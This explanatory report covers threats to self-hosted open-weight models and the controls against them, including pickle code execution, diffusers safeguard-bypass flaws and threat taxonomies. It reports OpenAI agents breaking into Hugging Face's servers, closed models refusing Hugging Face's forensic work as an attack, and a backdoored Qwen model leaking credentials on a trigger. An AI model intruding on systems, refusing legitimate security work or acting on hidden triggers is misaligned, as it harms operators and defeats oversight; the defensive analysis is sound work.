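# Threats to self-hosted AI models and the security controls that answer them

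## What an organisation takes on when it runs a model itself

A self-hosted AI model is one that an organisation runs on machines it controls, instead of using it through a provider's online service. The machines may be in the organisation's own building or in a data centre where it rents capacity. Self-hosted models are usually open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds) so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic's Claude is closed-weight, meaning that Anthropic keeps the weights and customers send their questions to the company. Most organisations download open weights from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face.

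*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Cooley, begins by noting that open weight does not mean open source. The difference also matters for security, because publishers of open weights seldom release the training data. Without it, an organisation that downloads the weights cannot rebuild the model and compare it with the downloaded version.

### Why organisations do it

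The most obvious reason for an organisation to run its own model is privacy. A hospital that does so does not have to send patients' notes to another company. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running language models inside institutions, names hospitals, government agencies and firms with proprietary data as the natural users. ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business* cites research by the market analysts IDC in which half of the respondents in regulated sectors called full ownership and control of models and training data "critical".

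Cost can also favour self-hosting, though less reliably. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* considers a mid-sized hospital that handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or about 648,000 requests daily. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the hospital would pay $900,000 a year, while a server with four A100 graphics processors could carry the same load for a single payment of $150,000. The server figure covers only hardware, however, whereas the GPT-4o figure covers the full service. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate based on the total cost of ownership. It found that a small model pays for itself within a few months, a medium one in two years and a large one in five. It concluded that in-house hosting makes sense mainly for organisations that process at least 50 million tokens (word fragments) a month or must keep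 their data in a particular place.

Much of the saving also comes from choosing an open model, not from running it in-house. In a Capgemini survey of 500 executives, nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year (Marchandon, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, November 2026). Capgemini put the price of open-weight tokens 87% below that of closed ones on average, but a customer can buy open-weight tokens from a hosting company without owning a server. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on AI under an organisation's own control, reports a saving of 19.7% from running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in-house instead of buying it from outside hosts. Saving money is therefore a fairly weak reason on its own to take on the work described below.

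Independence is a better reason for some organisations. The *Thomson* team wanted to control uptime and to be able to leave any vendor that raised its prices. Hugging Face had a more urgent need. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, closed models treated its forensic work as an attack and refused to help, so its investigators turned to open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports.

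### The checks that a provider would otherwise perform

A company that sells access to a closed model can do a good deal of security work because every user reaches the model through its service. It can filter inputs and outputs, decide who gets access and enforce a usage policy, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sets out. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company can also maintain the system, as Microsoft does when it grades vulnerabilities in its AI systems by severity and issues security updates in response to reports.

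Cooley lists the responsibilities that pass to an organisation when it runs a model itself: access controls, infrastructure upkeep, monitoring of use, safeguards against inappropriate content, vulnerability management, and compliance with privacy and breach-notification law. A self-hosted model may also come without the indemnities that many hosted services offer for harmful or infringing output. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models that analyse system logs, adds the data that accumulates as a model is used, including stored prompts, retrieved documents and generated answers. The organisation holds this data on its own disks and is responsible for keeping it private.

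A provider can replace a flawed hosted model for every customer at once, but nobody can recall published weights. Each operator has to hear about the flaw, work out whether its own copy has it, and install a replacement.

The operator also cannot assume that the publisher has already done the testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. The review used the paper's own criteria, so it shows that publishers rarely test with the particular risks of open release in mind. The other 36 families may still have been tested in other ways.

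As a middle course, an organisation can buy access to an open-weight model from a managed host, which runs it on the host's own infrastructure. This often comes with contractual protection and established security controls, but the organisation's data again leaves its premises. Some hosts inspect the models they offer. Microsoft, for example, scans the most prominent models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Even so, Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* advises customers to test any model as part of their complete system, because a host cannot know what the model will do in that system.

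Companies are only beginning to get common guidance on this. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper with a shared taxonomy of the risks. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the network-security company Zentera Systems, calls self-hosting a "false comfort" for anyone who thinks it settles the security question. His reason is that the operator takes on patching, monitoring for abuse and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). Lee sells network isolation, so he has an interest in saying this, but the lawyers' list is much the same as his.

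### What is in the package

An organisation that downloads a model receives a model package, a folder containing different kinds of files. For a chat model with seven billion parameters (individual weights), small enough for a single graphics card, the Hugging Face repository typically holds a dozen or so files. Together they take up about 15 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights.

| File | What it holds | Data, instructions or code |
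|---|---|---|
| README.md (the "model card") and licence | The publisher's description, known limits and terms of use | Text for people, true or not |
| config.json | The shape of the network: number of layers, their width and so on | Data, though an entry can point the loading program to a code file |
| Several .safetensors files and an index | The weights | Data: numbers only |
| tokenizer.json and its settings | The vocabulary that turns text into numbered tokens and back | Data, though a changed entry alters what the model reads |
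| generation_config.json | Default settings for producing answers, such as how much randomness to allow | Data |
| Chat template | Rules that arrange standing instructions and user messages into one text for the model | A small program, whose output the model reads as instructions |
| Python files (in some packages only) | The network's design, where the loading software does not already know it | Code |

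The chat template and the Python files deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The serving software runs the template at every request and puts its output straight into the model's input, even though the template looks like a setting. The Python files are ordinary programs that run with whatever permissions the operator's account gives them.

The weights are harder to classify. Discussing licensing in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation says that a weights file "just looks like a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". The computer does not execute these numbers, but they determine everything the model does, including anything harmful that someone trained into it. Weights files are also large enough to hide malware. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that security agencies from eight countries issued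 jointly in March 2026, warns of malware hidden in pieces in weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not look, until another program reassembles it.

Weights come in three common file formats. Pickle-based files, which often end in .bin or .pt, store Python objects as steps for rebuilding them, and those steps can include running a program. Safetensors files hold a short description of the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers, and have no place for a program. GGUF files, often used to run compressed models on modest hardware, combine the weights, settings, tokenizer and usually the chat template in one file. The eight agencies recommend formats that hold weights but no executable code, and say that these rarely have significant downsides.

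### From publisher to user

The package passes through several hands before anyone types a question, and an attacker can interfere at every stage.

The publisher trains the model, often starting from someone else's. An attacker who can plant material in the training data or gain access to the publisher's systems can corrupt the model before its release. Every later copy will then be corrupt, even if it matches the original exactly. A malicious publisher can corrupt the model without a break-in, which is why ekr (2026), in a draft on AI security policy, calls local models only "somewhat safer" than hosted ones.

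The hub hosts the original model alongside versions altered by other people. Volunteers compress popular models, convert them to other formats, merge them and fine-tune them (train them further on new examples), then upload the results under their own names. Most of these versions are useful, but they make a malicious upload harder to spot when an attacker gives a doctored copy a similar name or takes over a trusted account. The hub's own checks help but are not dependable. The eight agencies cite research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without triggering the security checks. Changes made in good faith can also do harm. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a paper that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections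 without affecting its performance at ordinary tasks, so a user would notice nothing.

A careful organisation downloads a model package from the hub once, inspects it on an isolated machine and moves it to an internal store. All its servers then load the model from that store instead of directly from the hub. NCSC New Zealand recommends a registry of specific versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. The store is also a target, since someone with access to it can swap a file after the inspection or steal weights that the organisation has fine-tuned on confidential records. RAND, a US research organisation, lists isolated storage as a protection against theft and tampering.

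The next component is the serving program, which loads the weights into memory, applies the chat template and returns answers. It depends on many libraries, and an attacker may find a flaw in one of them or slip malicious code into an update. In 2024 an attacker compromised a published AI library so that installing it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. According to Lee, active supply-chain attacks still mainly hit developers' tools and public software repositories, while manipulated weights are largely confined to research and conference demonstrations. This is one vendor's view of its customers, and well-made backdoors would be hard to count in any case.

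Finally, there are the users and, increasingly, the software agents that act on the model's answers. An outsider who can reach the serving program over the network can use the model, overload it or search for stored prompts. Wherever its model runs, an agent with broad permissions can run a harmful command or leak a password.

### The basic security terms

Suppose a hospital wants to run a published model to summarise patients' letters. A *threat* is a way harm could happen, such as an outsider uploading a tampered copy of the model under a nearly identical name. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as a download script that accepts any package with roughly the right name. A *control* is a measure that reduces the risk, such as a rule that the script may fetch only one exact version from one named account. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the control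 in place. An attacker might still take over the named account, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept that risk.

Several controls use a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents by a standard method. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. To check that its 15-gigabyte download matches the publisher's file, the hospital computes the download's hash and compares it with the 64-character hash that the publisher posted. An attacker who controls the download page can defeat this check by replacing both the file and the posted hash.

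A *digital signature* closes that gap by tying the hash to a secret key that only the publisher holds. The hospital checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and a forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid one. NVIDIA signs models this way before putting them on its own hub. It uses one signature over a list of hashes that covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer, so nobody can replace a file unnoticed. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, treats such signing as the foundation of trust between model makers and users. Neither a hash nor a signature can detect changes made before publication.

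*Provenance* is verifiable information about that earlier history, including who produced a model, from what and by which steps. For the hospital's summariser, it could be a signed record that the model is a particular version of Qwen, fine-tuned by a named company on a named set of letters. Cisco (2026) argues that the publisher's name alone is not enough, because it identifies who released a model but not everything that went into it. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a system. If researchers find a flaw in a library, the hospital can use its AIBOMs to look up which of its applications use that library. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that incident responders who do not know a model's ancestry cannot tell whether a fault began in the model, in its parent or in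 later fine-tuning.

### Preventing, detecting and limiting damage

Some controls *prevent* an attack from working, while others *detect* it. A server that accepts only safetensors files will not run a program hidden in a pickle file, however well it is disguised. Detection includes scanning model files for malicious content, testing a model's answers against the expected ones, and monitoring for odd outputs once the model is in service. Detection protects only if it leads to action, so a scanner that blocks a package is more useful than one that only logs the finding. Detection tools are also hard to judge from outside, and NCSC New Zealand advises users to assess their effectiveness for themselves before relying on them.

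Controls that *limit damage* are designed for when something has already gone wrong. If the serving machine has no route to the internet, malware on it cannot send the hospital's letters to an outsider, and if the machine's account can read only one folder, the other folders are safe. Lee prefers this kind of control when money is short, because a network boundary works even if nobody foresaw the attack. He concedes that it takes planning and agreement between departments, which is often why companies buy monitoring tools first.

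None of the three kinds of control can replace another. A safe file format does not stop a model's weights from containing a backdoor, and a valid signature proves only who published a model, not that the model behaves well. Where a control is unavailable, as with the many unsigned models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the model's integrity as an open risk. A named person must then accept that risk or look for a different model.

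## How threats to self-hosted models are sorted into categories

An organisation needs a list of what can go wrong before it can choose among these controls, and many such lists exist. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a paper on recording AI risks in a form that software can read, describes an MIT collection of 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. MIT's researchers sorted the risks in two ways, by cause and by kind of harm. Another scheme, the risk atlas, groups risks by whether they begin in the training data, in the running of the model, in its output, in the actions of an agent, or outside the technology.

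Different tasks call for different ways of sorting threats. A team investigating an incident can start from the harm and work back to a cause, but a team vetting a new download has no harm to start from and needs to know which files to examine and whom to distrust. Five schemes are most relevant to self-hosted models, and each suits a different job.

### What each scheme sorts by

The eight-nation guidance, which Australia wrote and NCSC New Zealand and six other agencies co-signed, sorts risks by component. Its chapters cover data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, so a team can list the parts of its AI system and look up each one. Each chapter has "key questions" that a buyer can ask a supplier, such as how the supplier keeps malicious changes out of its training data. The guidance also covers risks that involve no attacker, such as poor or biased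 data, which has its own entry.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and means. The 2025 edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy names three long-standing goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output (an integrity violation) and extracting private information. For generative models, NIST adds misuse, which is getting around a model's restrictions. The attacker may control, for example, the training data, the model itself or only the questions the model receives. NIST also considers how much the attacker knows about the model's internals. An attacker can know everything about the internals of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and study the same file the victim uses.

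Each attack in the taxonomy has a code. In NISTAML.026, for example, "02" stands for integrity violations and the final 6 for model poisoning, which means malicious changes to a model. The numbering is not entirely consistent, because branch 05 groups attacks by their route, the supply chain, while the other branches group them by the attacker's goal. Model poisoning therefore has three codes: .011 for disrupting the service, .026 for corrupting its output, and .051 for a poisoned model that arrives through a supplier. The eight agencies attach NIST codes only to the risks in their data and model chapters. Their other chapters mostly describe familiar IT problems, such as a flawed library, which fall outside a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

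MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sorts threats by attack technique in a database called ATLAS. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks, and groups techniques by stage of attack, such as preparing resources, gaining initial access and stealing data. An analyst can reconstruct an incident by listing its techniques in order. The eight agencies match their guidance as a whole to one technique, AI Supply Chain Compromise, which MITRE subdivides by what the attacker tampered with, such as software, data or a model.

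The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation whose volunteers publish security advice, sorts threats by the risk they pose to an application. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the ten risks that its contributors consider most serious for software built on large language models. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for an instruction) comes first, supply chain third, and data and model poisoning fourth. Several other entries concern what developers build around a model, such as "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. The list works well as a reminder for a development team, but because it has only ten entries, it groups very different attacks under one heading.

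The joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper that Scovetta announced in October 2026 sorts threats by the kind of risk a model poses to a business. According to Help Net Security, its five categories are cybersecurity, data protection, bias, content and the interaction between people and AI, and it also lists 30 narrower types of risk. The companies keep the taxonomy on GitHub, where anyone can propose revisions. They plan further papers on the systems and applications around a model.

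Test developers already use this taxonomy. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built 12 benchmarks with NVIDIA that cover the same five areas. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has added the taxonomy to its Safety Index, a leaderboard of open-weight and proprietary models. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Unlike a list of attack techniques, such scores let a buyer compare models. However, NVIDIA also publishes open models, so it has helped design tests that will be used on its own products.

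### The model chapter of the eight-nation guidance

The chapter on models is the most relevant part of the guidance for an organisation that downloads finished weights. It describes four risks and gives NIST codes for each.

| Risk | What the attacker does | NIST codes |
|---|---|---|
| Serialisation attack | Adds a program to the saved model or to a component that comes with it | Part of .05 (supply-chain attacks) |
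| Model poisoning | Changes the model so that it works badly or harmfully | .011, .026 and .051 (model poisoning) |
| Embedded malware, or "stegomalware" | Hides pieces of a program in the weights or metadata | Part of .05 (supply-chain attacks) |
| Evasion | Designs an input that the model will misjudge | .022 (evasion) and .025 (evasion without sight of the model's internals) |

Serialising a model saves it from a program's memory to a file, and an attacker can add malicious code during this step. The agencies extend this risk to code in a post-install script or in a preprocessing step, which prepares data for the model. Installing or loading the package may be enough to trigger the attack. A safe weights format therefore protects only one of the places where an attacker can put such code.

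NCSC New Zealand distinguishes three forms of poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, targeted poisoning adds bias or weakens the model on particular kinds of data, and backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. The agencies describe all three as hard to detect before testing. During testing, an ordinary set of questions should reveal a general loss of performance, but a backdoor will go undetected unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

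Embedded malware is easy to confuse with a serialisation attack, and the two share a NIST code. Unlike a serialisation attack, malware split up among the weights cannot start itself. An attacker can combine the two by putting a small launcher in a pickle-based file and the bulk of the malware in the weights. A format that holds no executable code would keep out the launcher but not the malware stored in the weights.

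Evasion differs from the other categories because the attacker does not need to tamper with the model. A spammer who keeps rewording a message until it gets past a filter is carrying out an evasion attack. The agencies include evasion in supply-chain guidance because developers should build some of a model's resistance to unusual inputs before deployment.

The chapter then lists eleven mitigations for all four risks without pairing each mitigation with one risk, although many descriptions mention one or more. Input and output monitoring, for example, may reveal evasion attempts, prompt injection or the odd outputs of a backdoored model. An organisation could adopt most of the list and still have a gap, because several measures address poisoning, but only the description of secure file formats specifically mentions serialisation attacks.

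Four of the mitigations apply when the package arrives. *Secure file formats* include weights-only files and settings that restrict the loading program to weights. *Trusted and transparent sources* are reputable publishers that disclose their training data sources, safety evaluations and known limitations. The agencies add that everything from the web remains untrusted, even from a good source. *Verification and provenance* covers hashes, signatures and a registry of approved versions. *Security tools* include scanners for malicious content, programs that simulate attacks, and performance evaluators.

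Three more controls help reveal a bad model through its behaviour or inner workings. *Performance testing* compares the model's results with expected ones, at the start and periodically afterwards. The agencies note that this fails if an attacker has also corrupted the reference data, so the operator has to protect the test set as well as the model. *Input and output monitoring* continues the comparison in daily use and has the same weakness. *Explainability* covers methods for finding which features of the data most influenced an answer, and the agencies also favour models that report their own reasoning. Such reports deserve caution when the model itself is suspect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation.

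Another three are mainly the responsibility of whoever trains the model. *Adversarial training* trains the model on inputs designed to make it fail. *Ensemble methods* train several models on different data and compare them, so that a compromised one stands out. The agencies accept that this may not be practical where the risk is low. *Reproducible builds* let users assemble the model from its published components and check that the result matches the published version. That would be valuable to a self-hosting organisation, but publishers would have to release training data that most withhold.

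The last mitigation, *model refining*, needs the most care. It means pruning (removing some of the weights), compressing or fine-tuning a model before use. This can break up embedded malware and weaken some kinds of poisoning, but it often reduces performance. Because the operator doesn't know exactly what each weight does, refining can also damage built-in protections, a harm that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn about. Refining changes the file's hash, so the operator must check the publisher's signature beforehand. Afterwards, the operator must repeat the safety tests and record the refined model as a new version.

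### One backdoored model under five schemes

One case shows how much the schemes differ. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Help Net Security reports that the altered model, running inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, leaked a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. Suppose a criminal did the same and uploaded the altered model to a hub, and a company's programmers downloaded it.

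| Scheme | Where the case belongs | What someone must know to place it |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC New Zealand and partners | Models, under backdoor poisoning | Which component the attacker changed |
| NIST | .026 and .051, model poisoning; possibly .023, backdoor poisoning | The attacker's goal and means |
| MITRE ATLAS | Several techniques in sequence: altering the model, publishing it, and compromising the victim's supply chain | The attacker's steps |
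| OWASP | Supply chain, and data and model poisoning | Which risk to the application came about |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | Probably cybersecurity or data protection, because the model gave away credentials | What the model did |

Each of the first four schemes has an entry that covers this case, in which someone tampered with the model before the victim received it, but the schemes differ in how many entries apply. At least two OWASP entries apply, because the programmers failed to check their supplier and ran a poisoned model. If Codex CLI could read credentials it did not need, a third entry, excessive agency, applies too.

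An attack's category can also depend on facts that the victim is unlikely to have. If the criminal had planted the harmful examples in a public dataset and an honest publisher had trained on them, the eight agencies would put the original attack in their data chapter. That chapter also includes NIST's code for backdoor poisoning, .023, under data poisoning, although the agencies list "backdoor poisoning" among the attacks on models. An attacker can also alter a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons (the small computing units of the network), which is plainly model poisoning under NIST's scheme. Yet in each case the programmers would have the same kind of evidence, a weights file and some stolen credentials.

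The Microsoft and NVIDIA categories avoid this difficulty, because someone can apply them without knowing how the backdoor got into the model. But a backdoor's category changes with its effect. A backdoor that slanted a model's assessments of job applicants would presumably fall under bias, although the attack and the necessary checks would be almost the same. The stolen-credentials model could also score well on a benchmark for any of the five categories, since a backdoored model behaves normally until it receives its trigger.

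The paper deals with tampering in a separate step before any of this testing. It advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A company that used only the five risk categories as its checklist could miss that step.

These differences make incident counts hard to compare. One company might log the Qwen case as a supply-chain compromise, another as model poisoning and a third as a data breach. A reader adding up their reports could not tell that all three had suffered the same attack.

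### Six classes by point of entry

An operator about to install a model knows which files have arrived, where they came from, which software will load them and who can reach the server, but usually cannot know the attacker's goal or methods. The six classes below therefore start from what the operator knows. They are a working synthesis of the five schemes, and no organisation has issued them as a standard.

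| Threat class | Asset harmed | Attacker's position | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load-time code execution | The machine that opens the package, and everything its account can reach | Anyone who can upload or alter a package | A pickle-based weights file or a Python file, at the moment of loading |
| 2. Hidden content | The model's answers and users' data, or the machine if another program runs hidden malware | Anyone who can upload, convert or repackage a model | The chat template, the metadata or unused parts of a file |
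| 3. Substituted model | The organisation's assurance that it has the model it chose | The owner of a look-alike account, or someone with control of a real account, the hub or the internal store | The download, or a later copy from one store to another |
| 4. Backdoored weights | The model's behaviour, and any system that acts on its answers | The publisher, a contributor of training data or someone who modifies the model later | Training, fine-tuning or direct editing, usually before the download |
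| 5. Compromised serving software | The server, the prompts passing through it and the weights in its memory | Someone who can alter a library or update, or who can send the server a harmful request or file | Installation, an update or a flaw in the running program |
| 6. Exposed deployment | Stored prompts and documents, private weights and computing capacity | An outsider on the network, or an insider with too much access | An unprotected network address, a weak login or open storage |

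Of the threats the eight agencies describe, serialisation attacks correspond to class 1, and embedded malware falls into class 2 until something runs it. Class 2 also includes instructions planted in a chat template, which are neither malware nor a change to the weights. Class 3 reflects Microsoft's and NVIDIA's emphasis on provenance, and class 4 covers backdoor poisoning as NIST and the agencies describe it. Class 5 matches the agencies' chapter on software, and class 6 draws on OWASP's concern with information disclosure and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

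Threat categories that look alike can usually be told apart by what fixes them. If restoring the original chat template fixes the problem, it was hidden content; a backdoor would remain because it is in the model's weights. Patching fixes a vulnerable serving program, but a fully patched server is still an exposed deployment if anyone on the internet can use it without a password.

Substitution and backdoors need separate classes because a model can have either problem without the other. A substituted model might be a harmless older version under the wrong name, while a publisher can release and validly sign a model that contains a backdoor. The criminal's version of Qwen belongs in class 4 if the criminal uploads it openly as a new fine-tuned model. If the criminal passes it off as Alibaba's original, it also belongs in class 3, and the operator should record both. Comparing it with Alibaba's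 official files would then expose the fake, but this method can't detect a backdoor in a model that has no official original.

The six classes leave out much of what the broader schemes cover, including evasion, bias, false answers and malicious instructions in documents that users submit. These can cause serious harm, but they also affect customers of closed models. Help Net Security quotes Scovetta as saying that open and closed models can share many underlying risks, and that the deployment determines how those risks materialise. The classes also omit flaws in processors and their firmware, because the eight agencies advise treating AI hardware like any other hardware.

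## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Load-time code execution is the first of the six threat classes, and it often requires no flaw in the victim's software. Pickle-based weights files and the Python files in some packages can run an attacker's code before the model answers any questions.

### Why a pickle file is a program

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Comments in Python's source code describe the file as a program for a "virtual pickle machine", a small interpreter inside Python. The machine runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP. It keeps its work on a stack, where each new object goes on top, and can save objects for later in a second store called the memo.

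Most pickle instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or combine objects into a list. The danger comes from two others, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL imports a function or class by name and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Both have legitimate uses. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safer model loading, gives the example of a model whose weights are in a separate file, so the pickle has to call a function to read them. But the machine that runs these instructions does not check whether a function has anything to do with rebuilding a model.

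The table traces a tiny pickle file that prints "hello". The file is a variant of an example on the *pickle* page of the Python documentation.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names "builtins" and "print" | Finds Python's print function | print |
| MARK | Puts down a marker to show where the inputs begin | print, marker |
| STRING, with the text "hello" | Adds the text | print, marker, "hello" |
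| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of inputs | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls print with that bundle, so "hello" appears on the screen | None (Python's empty value) |
| STOP | Hands the top object to the program that opened the file | empty |

The word appears at the REDUCE step, before the program that opened the file has received anything. In this example, the program then receives an empty value instead of a model, which a user would notice. But pickle also has an instruction that discards a result, so a harmful file can call its function, discard the result and then build a working model. Users therefore can't conclude that a file ran no other code just because its model loads and works normally.

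A pickle file stores a function's name, not its code, so an attacker can name a function that every Python installation already has, such as the one that runs operating-system commands. The file may then contain nothing that looks like malware in the usual sense. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the user's system, stole credentials or opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine.

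Early versions of Python tried to restrict which functions a pickle could call, but Python 2.3 removed those checks. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to promise that unpickling was safe, and no use of pickle justified the expense of that analysis. The documentation now advises users to unpickle only data they trust.

A user can inspect a suspicious file with a command, described on the Python documentation's *pickletools* page, that lists the file's instructions without running them. A similar command, which displays the stored object, does run them. Harmless models import functions too, so anyone reading the list has to know which imports are normal for the library that made the model. In the sample that Kellas and colleagues tested, models made with sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, imported five different functions and classes,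 while models made with the image-recognition library YOLOv11 imported 63.

### How many models still depend on pickle

Kellas and colleagues surveyed the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. At the last measurement, in March 2025, 16,661 repositories met that threshold, and about 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Together those repositories had about 2.1 billion downloads a month.

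That total overstates the exposure, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors, and a download does not show which format the user loaded. The remaining 400 million or so came from repositories that offered only pickle, so those users had no safer choice. Pickle was the only format for 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and for more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

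Monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025, although use of the whole hub was growing too. These figures are more than a year and a half old, and pickle's share may have fallen since. Kellas and colleagues expected pickle to remain a risk for several years, partly because PyTorch, the main software for building models, has traditionally used it.

The developers of large language models have mostly switched from pickle to safetensors. Meta released Llama 4 in safetensors, as did Alibaba with Qwen 3 and DeepSeek with R1. However, people who fine-tune such models sometimes upload an extra pickle file that records their training settings, even when the weights are in safetensors. An organisation's language model may also depend on smaller models that are still stored as pickle files. For example, a system that answers questions from internal documents usually needs a model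 to search them, and sentence_transformers is a common library for that job. The 76 pickle-based models in the sample from this library had 204 million downloads in March 2025.

### Python code in the repository

An attacker can also put ordinary Python code in the package. Hugging Face publishes two widely used loading libraries, transformers for text models and diffusers for models that generate images, video and sound. Both include code for many model designs, but a model with an unusual design needs its own. Its configuration file names a Python file in the repository, and the library runs that file by importing it.

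Hugging Face added a setting called trust_remote_code so that a model's custom code cannot run without the user's knowledge. The setting is off by default. When a model needs custom code, the library stops and shows an error message with the file's name and a suggestion to read it. A user who is satisfied with the code turns the setting on and tries again, so the protection depends on how well the user reviews the file. The setting has no effect on instructions inside a pickle.

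*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described flaws in the diffusers library that let a repository run Python code even if the user had never turned on the setting that allows this. The authors' employer, the security company Zafran, put the library's downloads at about seven million a month.

All the flaws had the same cause. The function that downloaded a model also checked it for custom code, and stopped if it found any that the user had not approved. A later step searched the downloaded files again and ran any custom code it found, relying on the earlier check. An attacker therefore only had to make the later step find code that the first had missed. The scores below use CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10.

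| Flaw | Severity | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | When the user requested no custom code, the later step still looked for a file called None.py, which the check did not count as custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The repository's owner could change it between the check and the main download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check examined a different repository from the one that supplied the code, or did not run at all because the model was already on the user's disk |

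Exploiting CVE-2026-45804 depended on luck. In Zafran's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository, and the attack worked only if the user did not already have the files. An attacker could not reliably target a specific person, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly swap the files for a moment and compromise a small share of the people downloading them.

CVE-2026-44513 is the most awkward for a careful organisation because it affects models loaded from a local folder, which is how a company loads a package it has inspected once and copied. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that diffusers skipped the download function for local models, and so skipped the check inside it. If the inspection had missed a Python component, the component would have run even with trust_remote_code off. For users who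 cannot update at once, OSV recommends searching local copies for unexpected Python files, especially in the folders that hold a model's components. That search is easy enough to include in every inspection.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in diffusers 0.38.0. That version runs the check in the function that every custom Python file passes through just before it loads, wherever the file came from. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. An organisation that installed updates promptly had the fix almost three months before Zafran published the details. Zaban and Shani say that the entry for CVE-2026-45804 appeared on 20 May, after the release, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated 15 July. An operator who relies on a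 single database may therefore learn of a flaw late.

Zaban and Shani report no attack that used these flaws. They also found a related weakness in transformers, which affects people who have already approved a repository's code. The library sometimes fetches the newest version of the Python file instead of the version that matches the configuration it has just read. The owner of a trusted repository could therefore replace harmless code with harmful code after users had reviewed it. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and users can avoid it by pinning the model, which means telling the library to fetch one exact version.

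The break-in at Hugging Face in the same month shows how much an attacker can gain from a file that people regard as data. By the company's account, which Zaban and Shani cite, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then took control of the machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal server clusters.

### Ways to keep the code from running

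The simplest control is to accept weights only in the safetensors format. Its files hold only numbers and a description of them, so an attacker has very little to abuse. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, and independent auditors have since examined it.

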